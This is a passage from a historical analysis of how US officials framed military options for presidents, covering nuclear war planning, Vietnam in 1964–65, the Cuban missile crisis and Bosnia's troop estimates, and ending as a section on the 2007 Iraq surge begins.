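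It is less clear whether Kennedy wanted Kaysen's alternative. He had asked whether other plans were possible rather than ordering one, and he was more interested in ways to avoid using nuclear weapons at all. He was already exchanging private letters with Khrushchev, who dropped the Berlin deadline on October 17.

### Five options, all of them large

McNamara got further by changing the planners' instructions. The Joint Chiefs disagreed among themselves about the guidance for the next plan, SIOP-63. In October 1961, McNamara sent them a redraft written mainly by Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon civilian. The final guidance divided the targets into nuclear forces, other military forces, and cities with their industry. It combined these into five attacks, some of which avoided cities. The planners needed eight months to turn the guidance into a plan, which took effect in August 1962.

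The guidance also set damage requirements that kept the attacks enormous. Planners had to provide a 90 percent chance of severe damage to nuclear sites, and significant damage to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. They assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow alone. A president could in theory choose among as many as 4,000 courses of action by combining attacks and withholding parts of them. Yet Burr concludes that Kennedy and McNamara still lacked the flexibility they thought they needed for anything short of all-out nuclear war. McNamara did not press for another thorough revision.

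This design lasted until the mid-1970s. *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) gives the approximate size of the five attacks as planned in 1971. In a "preemptive" attack, the United States strikes first because intelligence indicates that a Soviet attack is imminent.

| Attack | Targets | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive | Nuclear forces outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 1,700 |
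| Preemptive | The same, plus other military targets outside cities | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Preemptive | All of these, plus nuclear forces and industry in cities | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | All of these, including cities | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Nuclear and other military targets outside cities, and top command centers | 3,200 | 2,100 |

Even the smallest attacks used about as many weapons as the whole of SIOP-62. The president could exclude the command centers in Moscow, or a country such as China, but had no ready plan for only a few strikes.

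Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, heard about the options at the Pentagon on January 27, 1969, days after Nixon took office. They thought that no enemy would believe a threat to carry out such a plan and that no president could use it in a regional crisis. After an exercise aboard an airborne command post that May, Nixon's chief of staff wrote in his diary that the president had asked many questions about the "kill results," which obviously worried him.

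### Five years of requests

Kissinger began asking for smaller options almost at once. The Joint Chiefs replied in a 1969 report that the plan was fine and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the cover memo. A Pentagon study he requested in July 1969 found that the United States could carry out a preplanned attack well, but that its command centers were too vulnerable and too limited to manage a small nuclear war.

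In March 1970, Kissinger flew to SAC's headquarters to learn more about what the president could order. General Bruce Holloway, who headed both SAC and the planning staff, reported to his superiors that certain aspects of the plan "were deliberately not gone into." Holloway may only have been following normal secrecy rules, but his staff had still withheld information from the president's adviser.

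Civilians caused some of the delay too. At a meeting in July 1970, Kissinger attacked the "horror strategy" and asked for a study, but Nixon showed little enthusiasm. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird commissioned an analysis a few weeks later, and the Joint Chiefs took eight months to finish it. In early 1972, Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, to lead a panel on the war plans. The panel proposed keeping the major attacks and adding selective and limited ones. An interagency study followed in 1973, when the Pentagon changed secretaries twice.

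That August, Kissinger told officials that it was "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people. He wanted the officers to start planning before Nixon had signed anything. The director of the Joint Staff replied that new options could take up to two years, partly because nobody was sure which targets to choose.

Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on January 17, 1974. It called for a broad range of limited options that might end a war at the lowest possible level of fighting. In his covering memo, *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger told Nixon that there had been no presidential guidance on planning for nuclear war until then, and that the Joint Chiefs had developed the only options. Kissinger exaggerated, since Eisenhower had approved the target mix and the 75 percent minimum in 1960. But no earlier president had directly asked the Pentagon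 for limited options.

### Why the order took years to carry out

In a memo, Kissinger promised Nixon a first set of limited options within three months. In April 1974, the Pentagon instead issued guidance that covered the large attacks in detail and the limited ones only in general terms. A revised war plan, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976, and usable limited options came even later. A Carter-era document in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy* calls NSDM-242 a major advance because it gave civilian leaders an opportunity to play a greater part in nuclear planning. Civilian leaders still depended on the planning staff in Omaha to write the plans.

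Secrecy made that dependence worse, because few people outside the staff knew enough to draft an alternative or challenge an estimate. By 1973 SAC officers were studying other attack options, but it is unclear how much they knew about the review in Washington. General John Meyer, Holloway's successor, told a visiting official that designing limited options would require a presidential directive, while the White House was waiting for the military to suggest what such a directive could contain. Davidson describes the same circle of goals and options in ordinary war planning.

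The old targeting rules also survived in a new form. The 1974 guidance called for damaging about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese economic base for war and allowed damage expectations of 90 percent or more, so some targets still needed several weapons each. The calculations included blast but not fire, so they understated the destruction each weapon would cause.

Some of the obstacles were technical. James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, had argued a year earlier that small strikes on nuclear forces would require far more accurate missiles. In *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, Colby blames the slow progress on bureaucratic inertia, changes of leadership and fears of instability, but thinks the difficulty of building and planning for a realistic limited capability may have mattered most. His emphasis on practical difficulty is more convincing because, as an advocate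 of limited options, he had reason to blame reluctant officers instead.

The planners also doubted that limited strikes would stay limited. In 1961, Kaysen found that they increasingly feared the Soviets would learn of any new flexibility and be more tempted to attack. SAC objected in its history of SIOP-63 that nobody could know whether the Soviets would spare American cities in return. In 1973, Meyer doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack of more than a few missiles as limited, especially in a crisis.

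Not all officers agreed with him. General Richard Yudkin of the air force argued in 1969 that selective strikes would make American promises to allies more believable, and that both sides would resist escalating to all-out war. Some civilians shared the planners' doubts. In December 1973, State Department staff warned Kissinger that the new policy could weaken deterrence and make leaders overconfident about controlling a nuclear war. Kissinger wrote on their paper that it was good but that he disagreed with much of it.

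Kissinger expected the Soviets to look for excuses not to escalate. In August 1974, seven months after Nixon signed the directive, the CIA judged in a study that the Soviets might prepare for limited nuclear operations in Europe or against China, but were less likely to adopt the idea for intercontinental strikes. This judgment gave some support to the planners' doubts about limited attacks on the Soviet Union itself.

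## Vietnam, 1964 to 1965: the middle option between two unacceptable ones

Civilians wrote most of the options that took the United States into a ground war in Vietnam. In 1964, American advisers, aircraft and money were propping up the government of South Vietnam against the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. On November 1, two days before the US presidential election, the guerrillas shelled an airbase at Bien Hoa and killed four Americans. President Lyndon Johnson did not retaliate, but he appointed a working group to review the whole policy and give him alternatives.

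William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, chaired the group. Its other members came from the State Department, the Pentagon's civilian staff, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who sent one officer, Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin. Bundy drew up the options with John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense. The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* names the two civilians as the drafters of the summary paper for Johnson's senior advisers.

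### Options A, B and C

*Military Pressures Against NVN*, part of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, follows the options from draft to draft. Option A was to continue current operations, with reprisals for major attacks. Option B added heavy bombing of North Vietnam, at a fairly rapid pace and without a break, until Hanoi stopped supporting the war. Option C added an offer to negotiate and lighter bombing, which would begin with supply routes in Laos and grow step by step.

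The volume's detailed account makes clear that the group favored C, although a chronology in the same volume names B. The group thought B had the best chance of full success but could start a major war, possibly with China. It judged C less risky than B and more likely than A to achieve at least some of what the United States wanted. Even so, it expected little from C. It thought that, at best, Hanoi might pretend to comply and wait for another chance to subvert the South.

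The November options did not include withdrawal. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes an October paper with five options. Two of them relied on talks without new military force, and neither became a separate option in November. In early drafts, Bundy also set out lesser aims in case South Vietnam could not be saved, such as buying time to strengthen the rest of Asia. He warned that guaranteeing a non-communist South Vietnam could take a ground war on the scale of the Korean War, and possibly nuclear weapons.

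Mustin replied that there was no alternative to holding South Vietnam. The final paper mentioned the lesser aims mainly to discuss their drawbacks, and it softened the warning, citing only some risk of a major conflict. Here Mustin did influence the list of options, by making the fallback look worse, which made a larger plan easier to accept.

Mustin also challenged the intelligence members' estimates that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from the South and that bombing was very unlikely to break Hanoi's will. After he objected, the group gave more weight to the physical damage bombing could do. The intelligence was probably not rigged, because the CIA's *Comment on the (Bundy) Vietnam Working Group Papers* (1964) called the papers' intelligence judgments generally sound and "untrammeled by policy wish."

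### An option the chiefs disowned

The Joint Chiefs wanted heavy bombing, and their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, favored Option B when the senior advisers met on November 24. In written comments, however, the chiefs denied that B was "a valid formulation" of any authoritative view they knew of. They wanted an intense campaign that could stop early if it achieved its goals, but over the month the drafters had made B faster and less flexible.

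According to the Pentagon Papers, the drafters may have hardened B partly to make it unattractive to Johnson, and supporters of C had attached the chiefs' name to B. If so, civilians had turned officers' advice into an option meant to be rejected. No document states this motive, so it is an inference.

The chiefs answered with their own list of five courses, from withdrawal to intense bombing. They pointed out that the group's paper implied withdrawal without naming it as an option. Option C was the middle course on their list, and they said only the two stronger courses had a real prospect of success.

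Meanwhile the group's three options had grown more alike. The drafters added light attacks on the North to an extended version of A and toughened C's bombing and negotiating terms. Robert Johnson, a member from the State Department, objected that the new C hardly differed from B. By the end of the month, all three options included pressure on the North and set terms for talks that Hanoi would not accept. The Pentagon historians concluded that the compromises had ended up "precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options."

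Maxwell Taylor, now ambassador in Saigon, proposed an extended Option A followed by the first stages of Option C, and the senior advisers turned this into a two-phase plan. On December 1, Johnson approved the first phase, about thirty days of slightly heavier operations that included air raids in Laos. He accepted the second phase, a gradually growing air campaign against the North, only in principle, and made it depend on political reform in Saigon.

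### How the commitment grew

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara limited the first phase of raids in Laos to two missions a week, with four aircraft each. On Christmas Eve, the Viet Cong bombed American officers' quarters in Saigon and killed two people. Taylor and the chiefs asked for a reprisal, but the administration refused, which shows that Johnson could still hold back when his military advisers wanted more.

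The condition he had set for the second phase did not last. South Vietnam's generals purged their civilian government in December, and by the end of January William Bundy, McNaughton and Taylor wanted to bomb the North whether or not Saigon reformed. American envoys had also told allied governments to expect the bombing, which made it harder to call off.

McGeorge Bundy, William's brother and Johnson's national security adviser, pressed for a decision on January 27, 1965. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1965), he asked for a private meeting for himself and McNamara and set out two alternatives, which Gelb and Betts quote in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). Johnson could use American military power to force a change in communist policy, or negotiate to save what little he could. Bundy wrote that he and McNamara had supported the president's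 middle course until then, but that "the time has come for harder choices." Gradual bombing of the North began within weeks.

In June, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for enough troops to bring the force to 44 battalions, including allied ones. According to The VVA Veteran, he could not predict how many troops the war would eventually need, but he expected it to be long. McNamara gave Johnson the numbers in a memo of July 20. Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara's Memo to President Johnson* lists them as about 175,000 American troops in 1965, perhaps 100,000 more in early 1966, and possibly more later.

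The memo, like the version in Sage American History's *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, gave Johnson three options: withdraw, hold at about 75,000 troops, or expand the force substantially. McNamara recommended expansion, the largest option. He wrote that the terms of a withdrawal would almost certainly be humiliating. Holding was the middle option, but he described it as a slow defeat, "playing for the breaks" while the American position probably grew weaker.

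Johnson then found a middle option of his own. The historian Aurélie Basha i Novosejt writes that McNamara wanted to call up reserves and raise taxes along with the escalation, but that Johnson escalated without matching resources. On July 27, Johnson set out five choices for the National Security Council, from all-out bombing to going home, and chose to give his commanders the troops they wanted without putting the country on a war footing. The next day he announced an increase from 75,000 to 125,000 troops and said more would follow, but he did not mention the figure of 175,000.

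| Decision | Doing less | What Johnson approved | Doing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1964 | Continue current operations | Slightly heavier operations, with bombing of the North agreed in principle | Rapid, heavy bombing |
| Early 1965 | Negotiate to save what was left | Gradual bombing of the North | The chiefs' intense bombing campaign |
| July 1965 | Withdraw, or hold at 75,000 troops | 125,000 troops, with more to follow | The same build-up with a reserve call-up and higher taxes |

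Each step was moderate compared with the alternatives in the last column, but the commitment that counted as "doing less" also grew. In July 1965, the cautious choice short of withdrawal was to keep 75,000 troops in Vietnam. Gelb and Betts count at least eight decisions on troop levels under Johnson, which eventually took the force above half a million.

*The National Interest's "Option C" and Other Gimmicks (2013)* argues that a series of middle options can lead officials to make very large choices without necessarily noticing. Johnson had some warning, though. At a White House meeting on July 21, McNamara said his plan would add about 600,000 men to the armed forces by mid-1966, and Johnson asked him to explain "why we need to risk those 600,000 lives."

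### George Ball's case for cutting losses

The State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, which Johnson's aide Jack Valenti took that day, also record the only argument for leaving. McNamara first passed round his paper and said that Taylor, Westmoreland and others had agreed to its specific recommendations, but that the rest was his own view. The military therefore backed the troop figures, but McNamara, a civilian, had written the argument for them.

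Before Johnson arrived, his advisers were discussing when to announce the build-up and how to show unanimity. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted civilians to testify to Congress, to dispel the feeling that the military was making the decisions.

Johnson came in and asked repeatedly for alternatives. George Ball, the under secretary of state, said the United States should accept its losses, let the Saigon government fall apart, and negotiate, which would probably end in a communist takeover. Johnson complained that Ball had pointed out the danger without proposing another course, and gave him the afternoon to present one. But Johnson had already said that losing now seemed more dangerous to him than risking more troops.

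That afternoon, Ball said the United States could not win. He said a long war would lose public support, as the Korean War had, and rising casualties would bring pressure to strike at the heart of North Vietnam. He suggested making demands that Saigon would refuse, so that it would ask the Americans to leave. Johnson asked whether other countries would then call the United States a paper tiger. Ball answered that it would be worse for the mightiest power in the world to be unable to defeat guerrillas.

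McNaughton and Ball disagreed about how bad it would be to leave Vietnam. Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online* reports that McNaughton assigned 70 percent of the American purpose there to avoiding a humiliating defeat, 20 percent to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better life for the South Vietnamese. With those weights, almost any build-up looked better than leaving. Ball thought the humiliation of leaving would be certain but limited and brief, and worth accepting to avoid a likely defeat after a much bigger war.

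Most of the others at the meeting rejected this. McGeorge Bundy called it a radical switch, against everything the administration had said and done. Rusk feared that communist governments would not know where to stop if the United States abandoned a commitment. In his memoirs, excerpted as *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)*, Johnson wrote that he was convinced a retreat would open the way to a third world war.

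Ball's option also lacked a worked-out plan. The previous November, the working group had touched on two ways of limiting the commitment, but nobody had developed either. McNamara, by contrast, could give troop numbers and dates. Gelb and Betts write that doubts like Ball's usually fare badly against a written promise of specific results from a specific number of men and dollars.

### Who was steering whom

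Gelb, a former Pentagon official, had directed the Pentagon Papers, so his book is not independent of them, but he and Betts draw a different lesson from the narrowed options. They describe a recurring "Option B" (sometimes "C") between "two patently unacceptable extremes of humiliating defeat and total war." It gave everyone part of what they wanted, so few officials could complain that the president had ignored them. In their view, presidents valued this because it kept the government together. The resulting policies succeeded politically in Washington, but they were full of contradictions, such as bombing more while trying to negotiate, and failed in Vietnam.

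On this account, the system did what presidents wanted. Presidents also shaped the advice they received. In 1961, John F. Kennedy arranged to receive the final recommendations on Vietnam in a memo that left out a request for combat troops. Gelb and Betts believe Johnson used Ball as a devil's advocate to tone down his other advisers and promote a middle option he preferred.

H. R. McMaster, a serving army officer who later became national security adviser, put more blame on individuals in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). He relied largely on previously secret recordings and transcripts of key meetings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dereliction of Duty* (1998). McMaster accuses Johnson and McNamara of deceit and the five Joint Chiefs of going along with it. Braestrup's review of the book, also titled *Dereliction of Duty*, recounts that in early 1964 the chiefs told Johnson he could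 only "win or get out." Johnson replied that he had an election to win first.

McMaster calls the chiefs "five silent men." According to Clifford (2007) in *Duty at All Costs*, McMaster says they stayed silent because they believed officers should stay out of politics, were loyal to the president and to their own services, and thought they could do more good by staying than by resigning and speaking out. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds the case less clear-cut. The chiefs adjusted their advice to suit the politicians and tried to make a bad strategy work, but it is debatable whether they should have openly defied the president.

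The records show that the chiefs voiced their disagreement inside the government in 1964. They submitted four formal proposals for strikes on the North during the few weeks the working group operated, and they rejected in writing the group's version of their views. McMaster's charge of silence fits July 1965 better. Wheeler supported McNamara's plan on July 21, and the notes contain no warning from him that it fell short of what the chiefs thought necessary. When Johnson asked why Hanoi would not match 100,000 new American troops, Wheeler said that larger enemy units would be easier to destroy.

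There is more evidence that Johnson and McNamara misled the public than that they misled the chiefs. Johnson announced 125,000 troops when McNamara's plan called for 175,000 that year, and Basha i Novosejt finds that McNamara manipulated the budget to hide the cost of the escalation. The working-group papers support a narrower complaint, that civilian officials may have distorted the chiefs' advice so that Johnson would reject it.

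Gelb and Betts are right that Johnson heard dissent and often did less than his advisers asked. The evidence that he ordered the narrow list of options in November 1964 is weaker. The Pentagon historians thought the White House had probably given the working group some guidance, but could not tell how much it mattered.

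## Cuba in 1962 and Bosnia from 1992 to 1995: estimates that ruled an option out

George Ball's case for leaving Vietnam had no worked-out plan behind it. Even an option with a plan can be dropped because of a single estimate, such as the number of troops it needs or its chance of success. This happened to a small air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and to American intervention in Bosnia thirty years later.

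### How a small air strike grew

On October 16, 1962, John F. Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* quotes his aide Theodore Sorensen as saying that a "surgical" strike on the missiles alone appealed at first to almost everyone, including Kennedy.

In August, Kennedy had asked the Pentagon to study ways to destroy any nuclear launch sites in Cuba, from a pinpoint attack to an invasion. The armed forces had one contingency plan for air attacks and two for invasion. General Walter Sweeney, who ran the air force's Tactical Air Command, spent September making the air plan more realistic. His staff built a model of the concrete aircraft shelters at Cuban airfields and used it for practice bombing. The planners were therefore well prepared to attack airfields before anyone had photographed a ballistic missile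 on the island.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the small strike from the first day. They agreed that they would rather do nothing than hit only the medium-range missiles, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. In a White House transcript reproduced by Alpha History, Kennedy heard that the chiefs thought such an attack would leave too many weapons in Cuba. Nobody had yet worked out how many sorties (flights by a single aircraft) the attack would take.

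The Joint Staff did that overnight for five possible strikes. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17* give the results.

| Strike | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Medium-range missiles and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | The same, plus MiG fighters and IL-28 bombers | 104 |
| III | The same, plus other aircraft, air defense missiles, other surface missiles and missile boats | 194 |
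| IV | All significant military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | The same, plus tanks | 2,002 |

These figures did not explicitly allow for fighter escorts, attacks on air defenses or reconnaissance afterward, and a few days later the planners had to raise them substantially. General Maxwell Taylor, by then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested that the White House already had the old numbers. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," he told them. According to the notes, the chiefs also wanted their opposition to a missiles-only strike on record because they might otherwise be blamed if it went wrong. The notes were made in 1976 from transcripts that have apparently since been destroyed, so historians cannot check the wording.

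Each addition had a military reason. The IL-28s could carry nuclear bombs. The MiGs could reach Florida, and American air defenses faced the Soviet Union rather than the Caribbean. The air force firmly opposed sending pilots against a target before suppressing the defenses around it. Planners also defined success as a 90 percent chance of destroying the targets, at a time when a fast jet rarely hit anything small in one pass. They kept adding targets to the list as new photographs came in.

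By October 18, Kennedy's top civilian and military advisers agreed that the third strike was the smallest workable one. Kennedy and one or two others kept returning to the 52-sortie option, but it had lost nearly all its support.

### What Sweeney told Kennedy

On October 20, Robert McNamara argued for a naval blockade. The National Security Council's *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* record his view that a blockade would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a surprise attack, which was contrary to American tradition. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade, and he asked Taylor how many an air strike could destroy.

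Taylor favored a strike. Earlier that day he had told the chiefs he would promise Kennedy "every reasonable chance of hitting all those missiles," according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. Kennedy decided to prepare a blockade but kept an air strike in reserve.

Kennedy questioned Sweeney in person the next morning. Under the plan recorded in Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), six aircraft would attack each of 32 to 36 launchers, which would take about 250 sorties. About 100 more sorties would deal with nearby air defense missiles and cover three MiG airfields. Sweeney strongly recommended destroying the MiGs and IL-28s as well, which brought the total to 500.

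Taylor then said, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles." Intelligence officers had located about 30 missiles and assumed there were about 48, so even the best result would destroy about 27 and leave about 21. Fewer could have been fired, because the Americans had located 36 of about 40 launchers and thought only 8 to 12 missiles were operational.

A 90 percent success rate was not enough for what Kennedy wanted. Suppose each of 30 missiles has a 90 percent chance of being destroyed, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none survives is only about 4 percent. Attacking every missile twice with the same force would raise that chance to 74 percent, and attacking three times would raise it to 97 percent. Near certainty would have required many more aircraft, just as high damage requirements had enlarged the nuclear war plan.

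Sweeney, Taylor and McNamara also told Kennedy that more strikes would have to follow on later days and would inevitably lead to an invasion. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, objected that a strike would be "a Pearl Harbor type of attack" and could lead to general nuclear war.

Sweeney wanted the air strike, so he was not exaggerating its difficulty to avoid a fight. If officers padded the plan, they did so to get a larger attack, and some of Kennedy's advisers later suspected that the officers wanted to force him into an invasion. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, complained that the military had obscured a narrow proposal with additions from its drill book. But Kennedy also came to prefer the larger version. Taylor told the chiefs that the president had said "if we make the strike we will do the whole job," according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS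 meetings, October 21*.

Kennedy had other reasons to hold back. On October 19, he told the chiefs that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets "a clear line to take Berlin," according to History News Network. He had also chosen the blockade a day before he met Sweeney. The estimate probably mattered most in ruling out a quick strike, since he said on October 22 that he had not really given up on one until the previous morning.

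The blockade would destroy no missiles, but Kennedy held the strike to a higher standard because a missile that survived an attack might be fired in reply. Without that standard, the 90 percent estimate would not have ruled out the strike.

### The second look at the strike

The political scientist Graham Allison argued in the late 1960s that what Sweeney had told Kennedy was false. In his account, the air force never studied a surgical strike in detail during the first week. It had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would catch them. In the second week, civilian experts reexamined the question, found that moving and reassembling a missile took six days, and made the surgical strike an option again.

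Later records contradict part of this. The planners had estimated a missiles-only strike by October 17, and the 90 percent figure came from standard calculations based on practice bombing. Moving a missile might have taken about two days, although American aircraft could have tracked anything that large. Allison's revised account, written with a historian, no longer calls Sweeney's figure false.

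The strike also became easier during the second week. Low-level flights located the targets more precisely, and fighters moved to Florida to guard against the MiGs. Kennedy had feared that missiles might be fired during an attack, but experts found that they were eight hours from launch. On October 25, McNamara told Kennedy that a few aircraft would soon have a fair chance of destroying them. Taylor had predicted the opposite, saying that it was "now or never" for a strike because the missiles would be operational within days, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

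The chiefs still preferred a large attack. By October 27 they were recommending 1,080 sorties on the first day and then an invasion, according to a first-person account in Time. The Pentagon estimated 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days, even without nuclear explosions, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2012). The Time account adds that the CIA thought the nuclear warheads had not yet arrived, when 162 were already in Cuba. The military's estimates of the aircraft needed may have been too high, but American officials underestimated how dangerous an attack would be.

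### 400,000 troops for Bosnia

War broke out in 1992 when Bosnia left Yugoslavia. Bosnian Serb forces, backed by Serbia, seized most of the country, besieged its capital, Sarajevo, and killed or expelled non-Serbs. That August, senators asked what it would take to stop the Serb forces. Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey, an assistant to Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that ending the fighting could require around 400,000 troops. Davidson and colleagues write that estimates of this size "paralyzed" the Clinton administration, which took office the following January.

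Powell's objections went beyond numbers. In 1984, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger set six conditions for using force, including a vital interest, clear objectives, an intention to win and public support. Powell updated these conditions and wrote them into military doctrine. In "Why Generals Get Nervous," an October 1992 New York Times article, he argued that leaders should know what they want to achieve before using force. He distrusted limited bombing because, if it failed, its supporters would call for a little more. He also described the Bosnian war as an ethnic conflict with very old roots, which implied that a brief intervention would settle nothing.

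Powell's standing made him hard to contradict. He had been chairman during the victory over Iraq in 1991. Madeleine Albright, then ambassador to the United Nations, recalled that he could seem like the only "grown-up" in the room.

The estimate suited presidents who were already reluctant. George H. W. Bush was running for reelection and did not want to send ground troops. Clinton had promised a tougher policy, and in the spring of 1993 his administration proposed arming the Bosnian government and bombing the Serbs. European governments refused, partly because their peacekeepers in Bosnia would have been exposed to retaliation. Powell retired that September, and the United States kept its ground troops out for two more years. Both administrations seem to have deferred to the estimate at least partly to avoid political damage, since they could cite the figure of 400,000 as a respectable reason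 for a choice they had other motives to make.

### Whether the Bosnia figure was inflated

In the late summer of 1995, NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs for about two weeks while the Croatian and Bosnian government armies were taking territory. The presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia signed a peace agreement on December 14. Clinton had promised 25,000 troops to police a settlement (Hillen, *Conditions for Sending U.S. Troops to Bosnia*, 1995). During 1996, about 16,500 American troops were in Bosnia and roughly 6,000 more were in support nearby (Congressional Research Service, *Bosnia*, 2002). The whole NATO force had 52,000 troops in October 1996 (Garamone, *Perry, Chairman Say Forces Out of Bosnia in March*, 1996).

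That was about an eighth of the 1992 estimate, and the force suffered few losses. The Congressional Research Service (2001) reported that by late 2001 enemy action had killed one American soldier there, who had picked up an unexploded munition, and that Congress had appropriated about $12 billion for Bosnia operations over ten years. In August 1996, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the NATO force a success in his testimony (Hughes 1996, *Bosnia*).

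Comparing the two figures directly is unfair to McCaffrey, because the 1996 force policed an agreement that all sides had signed, while one sent in 1992 might have had to fight. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing America's Military Options In Bosnia* put the Serbian army at about 135,000 active troops and 400,000 reservists, and the Bosnian Serb militia had about 67,000 more. A force of 400,000 would have been roughly twice the active Serb strength, a cautious but not absurd ratio. The CIA (1993) also expected intervening forces to take on refugees, civil administration and rebuilding.

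The figure is easier to criticize for its narrow scope, since it covered only the troops needed to end the whole war by occupying the country. In 1995, outside air power and local armies achieved the more limited goal of pushing the Serbs into a settlement. Powell had been skeptical of this kind of limited force. It might not have worked in 1992, when the Bosnian and Croatian armies were much weaker, but the discussion of 400,000 troops made that option harder to examine.

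Low estimates did harm in Bosnia too. In 1993, the UN Security Council declared several besieged towns "safe areas." A UN commander said protecting them required at least 7,500 more troops, but governments sent about 2,000. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured one of the towns, Srebrenica, and murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

### An option that never got a number

James Steinberg complained that General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, resisted even listing military options against al-Qaeda in the late 1990s. According to the 9/11 Commission, Clinton told Shelton that commandos dropping from helicopters would frighten the group. Officers replied that they lacked precise intelligence on where its leaders would be. Davidson and colleagues attribute such reluctance to a habit of holding back options that lack a clearly achievable end state.

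The officers had a point about intelligence, but civilians can test an estimate more easily than a refusal to provide one. If the military had said a raid needed 2,000 troops and had a one-in-five chance of success, the White House could have asked why, or decided the chance was worth taking.

### Shinseki's warning about Iraq

General Eric Shinseki's high estimate for occupying Iraq has held up much better. On February 25, 2003, weeks before the invasion, a senator asked him how many troops the occupation would need. Shinseki answered "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers," which was less specific than the range later attributed to him. Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, called the estimate "wildly off the mark." He said it was hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war, and that Iraq, unlike Bosnia,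 had no record of ethnic militias fighting each other.

Shinseki had commanded the NATO force in Bosnia, and a rough calculation from that mission supports his estimate for Iraq. In 1996, the force had 52,000 troops for about 4 million people, or 13 per thousand. At that ratio, Iraq, with 25 million people, would have needed 325,000 troops. The 1992 estimate for Bosnia was about 100 troops per thousand people, which makes sense only for a force that expects to fight a war.

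The occupation began with far fewer troops, and was followed by looting and then an insurgency. In 2006 General John Abizaid, who commanded US forces in the region, told the Senate that Shinseki had been right that more American, allied and Iraqi forces should have been available after the invasion. Nobody can know whether a larger force would have prevented the insurgency, because other decisions, such as dissolving the Iraqi army, also contributed to it. But Wolfowitz's confidence in a small force rested on assumptions about Iraqi society that turned out to be wrong.

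### Telling a padded estimate from a prudent one

Huntington observed that officers tend to err on the high side out of duty, so a high estimate alone is weak evidence of manipulation. Lyndon Johnson complained that his generals' only strategy was "more men!", but if he had cut every request, he would have cut the honest ones too. Close monitoring has the drawbacks that Feaver describes, so a leader needs a few questions that reveal a lot.

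A leader can usefully ask what the estimated force is for, and what half as many troops could achieve. Kennedy could partly tell this from the five proposed strikes on Cuba, because he could see how each group of targets raised the total. For Bosnia, a comparable list might have run from protecting aid convoys, through bombing in support of local armies, to occupying the country. An officer who can describe only the largest mission may have a good reason, but the leader still doesn't know whether a smaller one would work.

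A leader can also ask how an estimate was calculated. Sweeney's estimate of 250 sorties assumed six aircraft per launcher, so an outsider could ask what four per launcher would achieve, or whether the MiGs had to be destroyed at all. A prudent margin has an identifiable purpose, such as replacing aircraft that break down. If several offices each add a margin for the same risk, the total is padded even though each office was careful.

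Past operations provide another check on an estimate, but only if the missions match. For example, thirteen troops per thousand people is a reasonable starting point for policing a peace but a poor one for invading a country.

Knowing what an adviser wants also helps a president judge the adviser's estimate. Sweeney's admission that he could not guarantee destroying all the missiles is more believable because it hurt his own case. Taylor's estimate deserved more suspicion because it changed within a day from a reasonable chance of hitting every missile to hitting 90 percent of the known ones. The second figure may have been based on better information, but Kennedy would have had good reason to ask what had changed.

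Outsiders can recheck the assumptions, as civilian experts did in the second week of the Cuban crisis, but they need enough time and access to the planners' data. They also have their own preferences. Before the invasion of Iraq, civilians demanded justification for the high troop estimate and asked much less about the low one. A leader should ask what would happen if each estimate were wrong. Extra troops cost money and leave other regions short, but the leader can send them home. If a force is too small, the people it was supposed to protect may die before reinforcements arrive, which may take months.

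## Iraq, 2006 to 2007: a president who took an option his commanders had not offered

On January 10, 2007, George W. Bush announced that he was sending five more brigades to Iraq, a decision soon known as the surge. His commander in Baghdad had recommended two at most, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had been reluctant to send any. Unlike in Vietnam and Cuba, the officers wanted to do less than the president did. The surge is a good test of whether the people who write the options always decide. If they did, Bush should have ended up with something close to his commanders' plan.

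### What the commanders would accept

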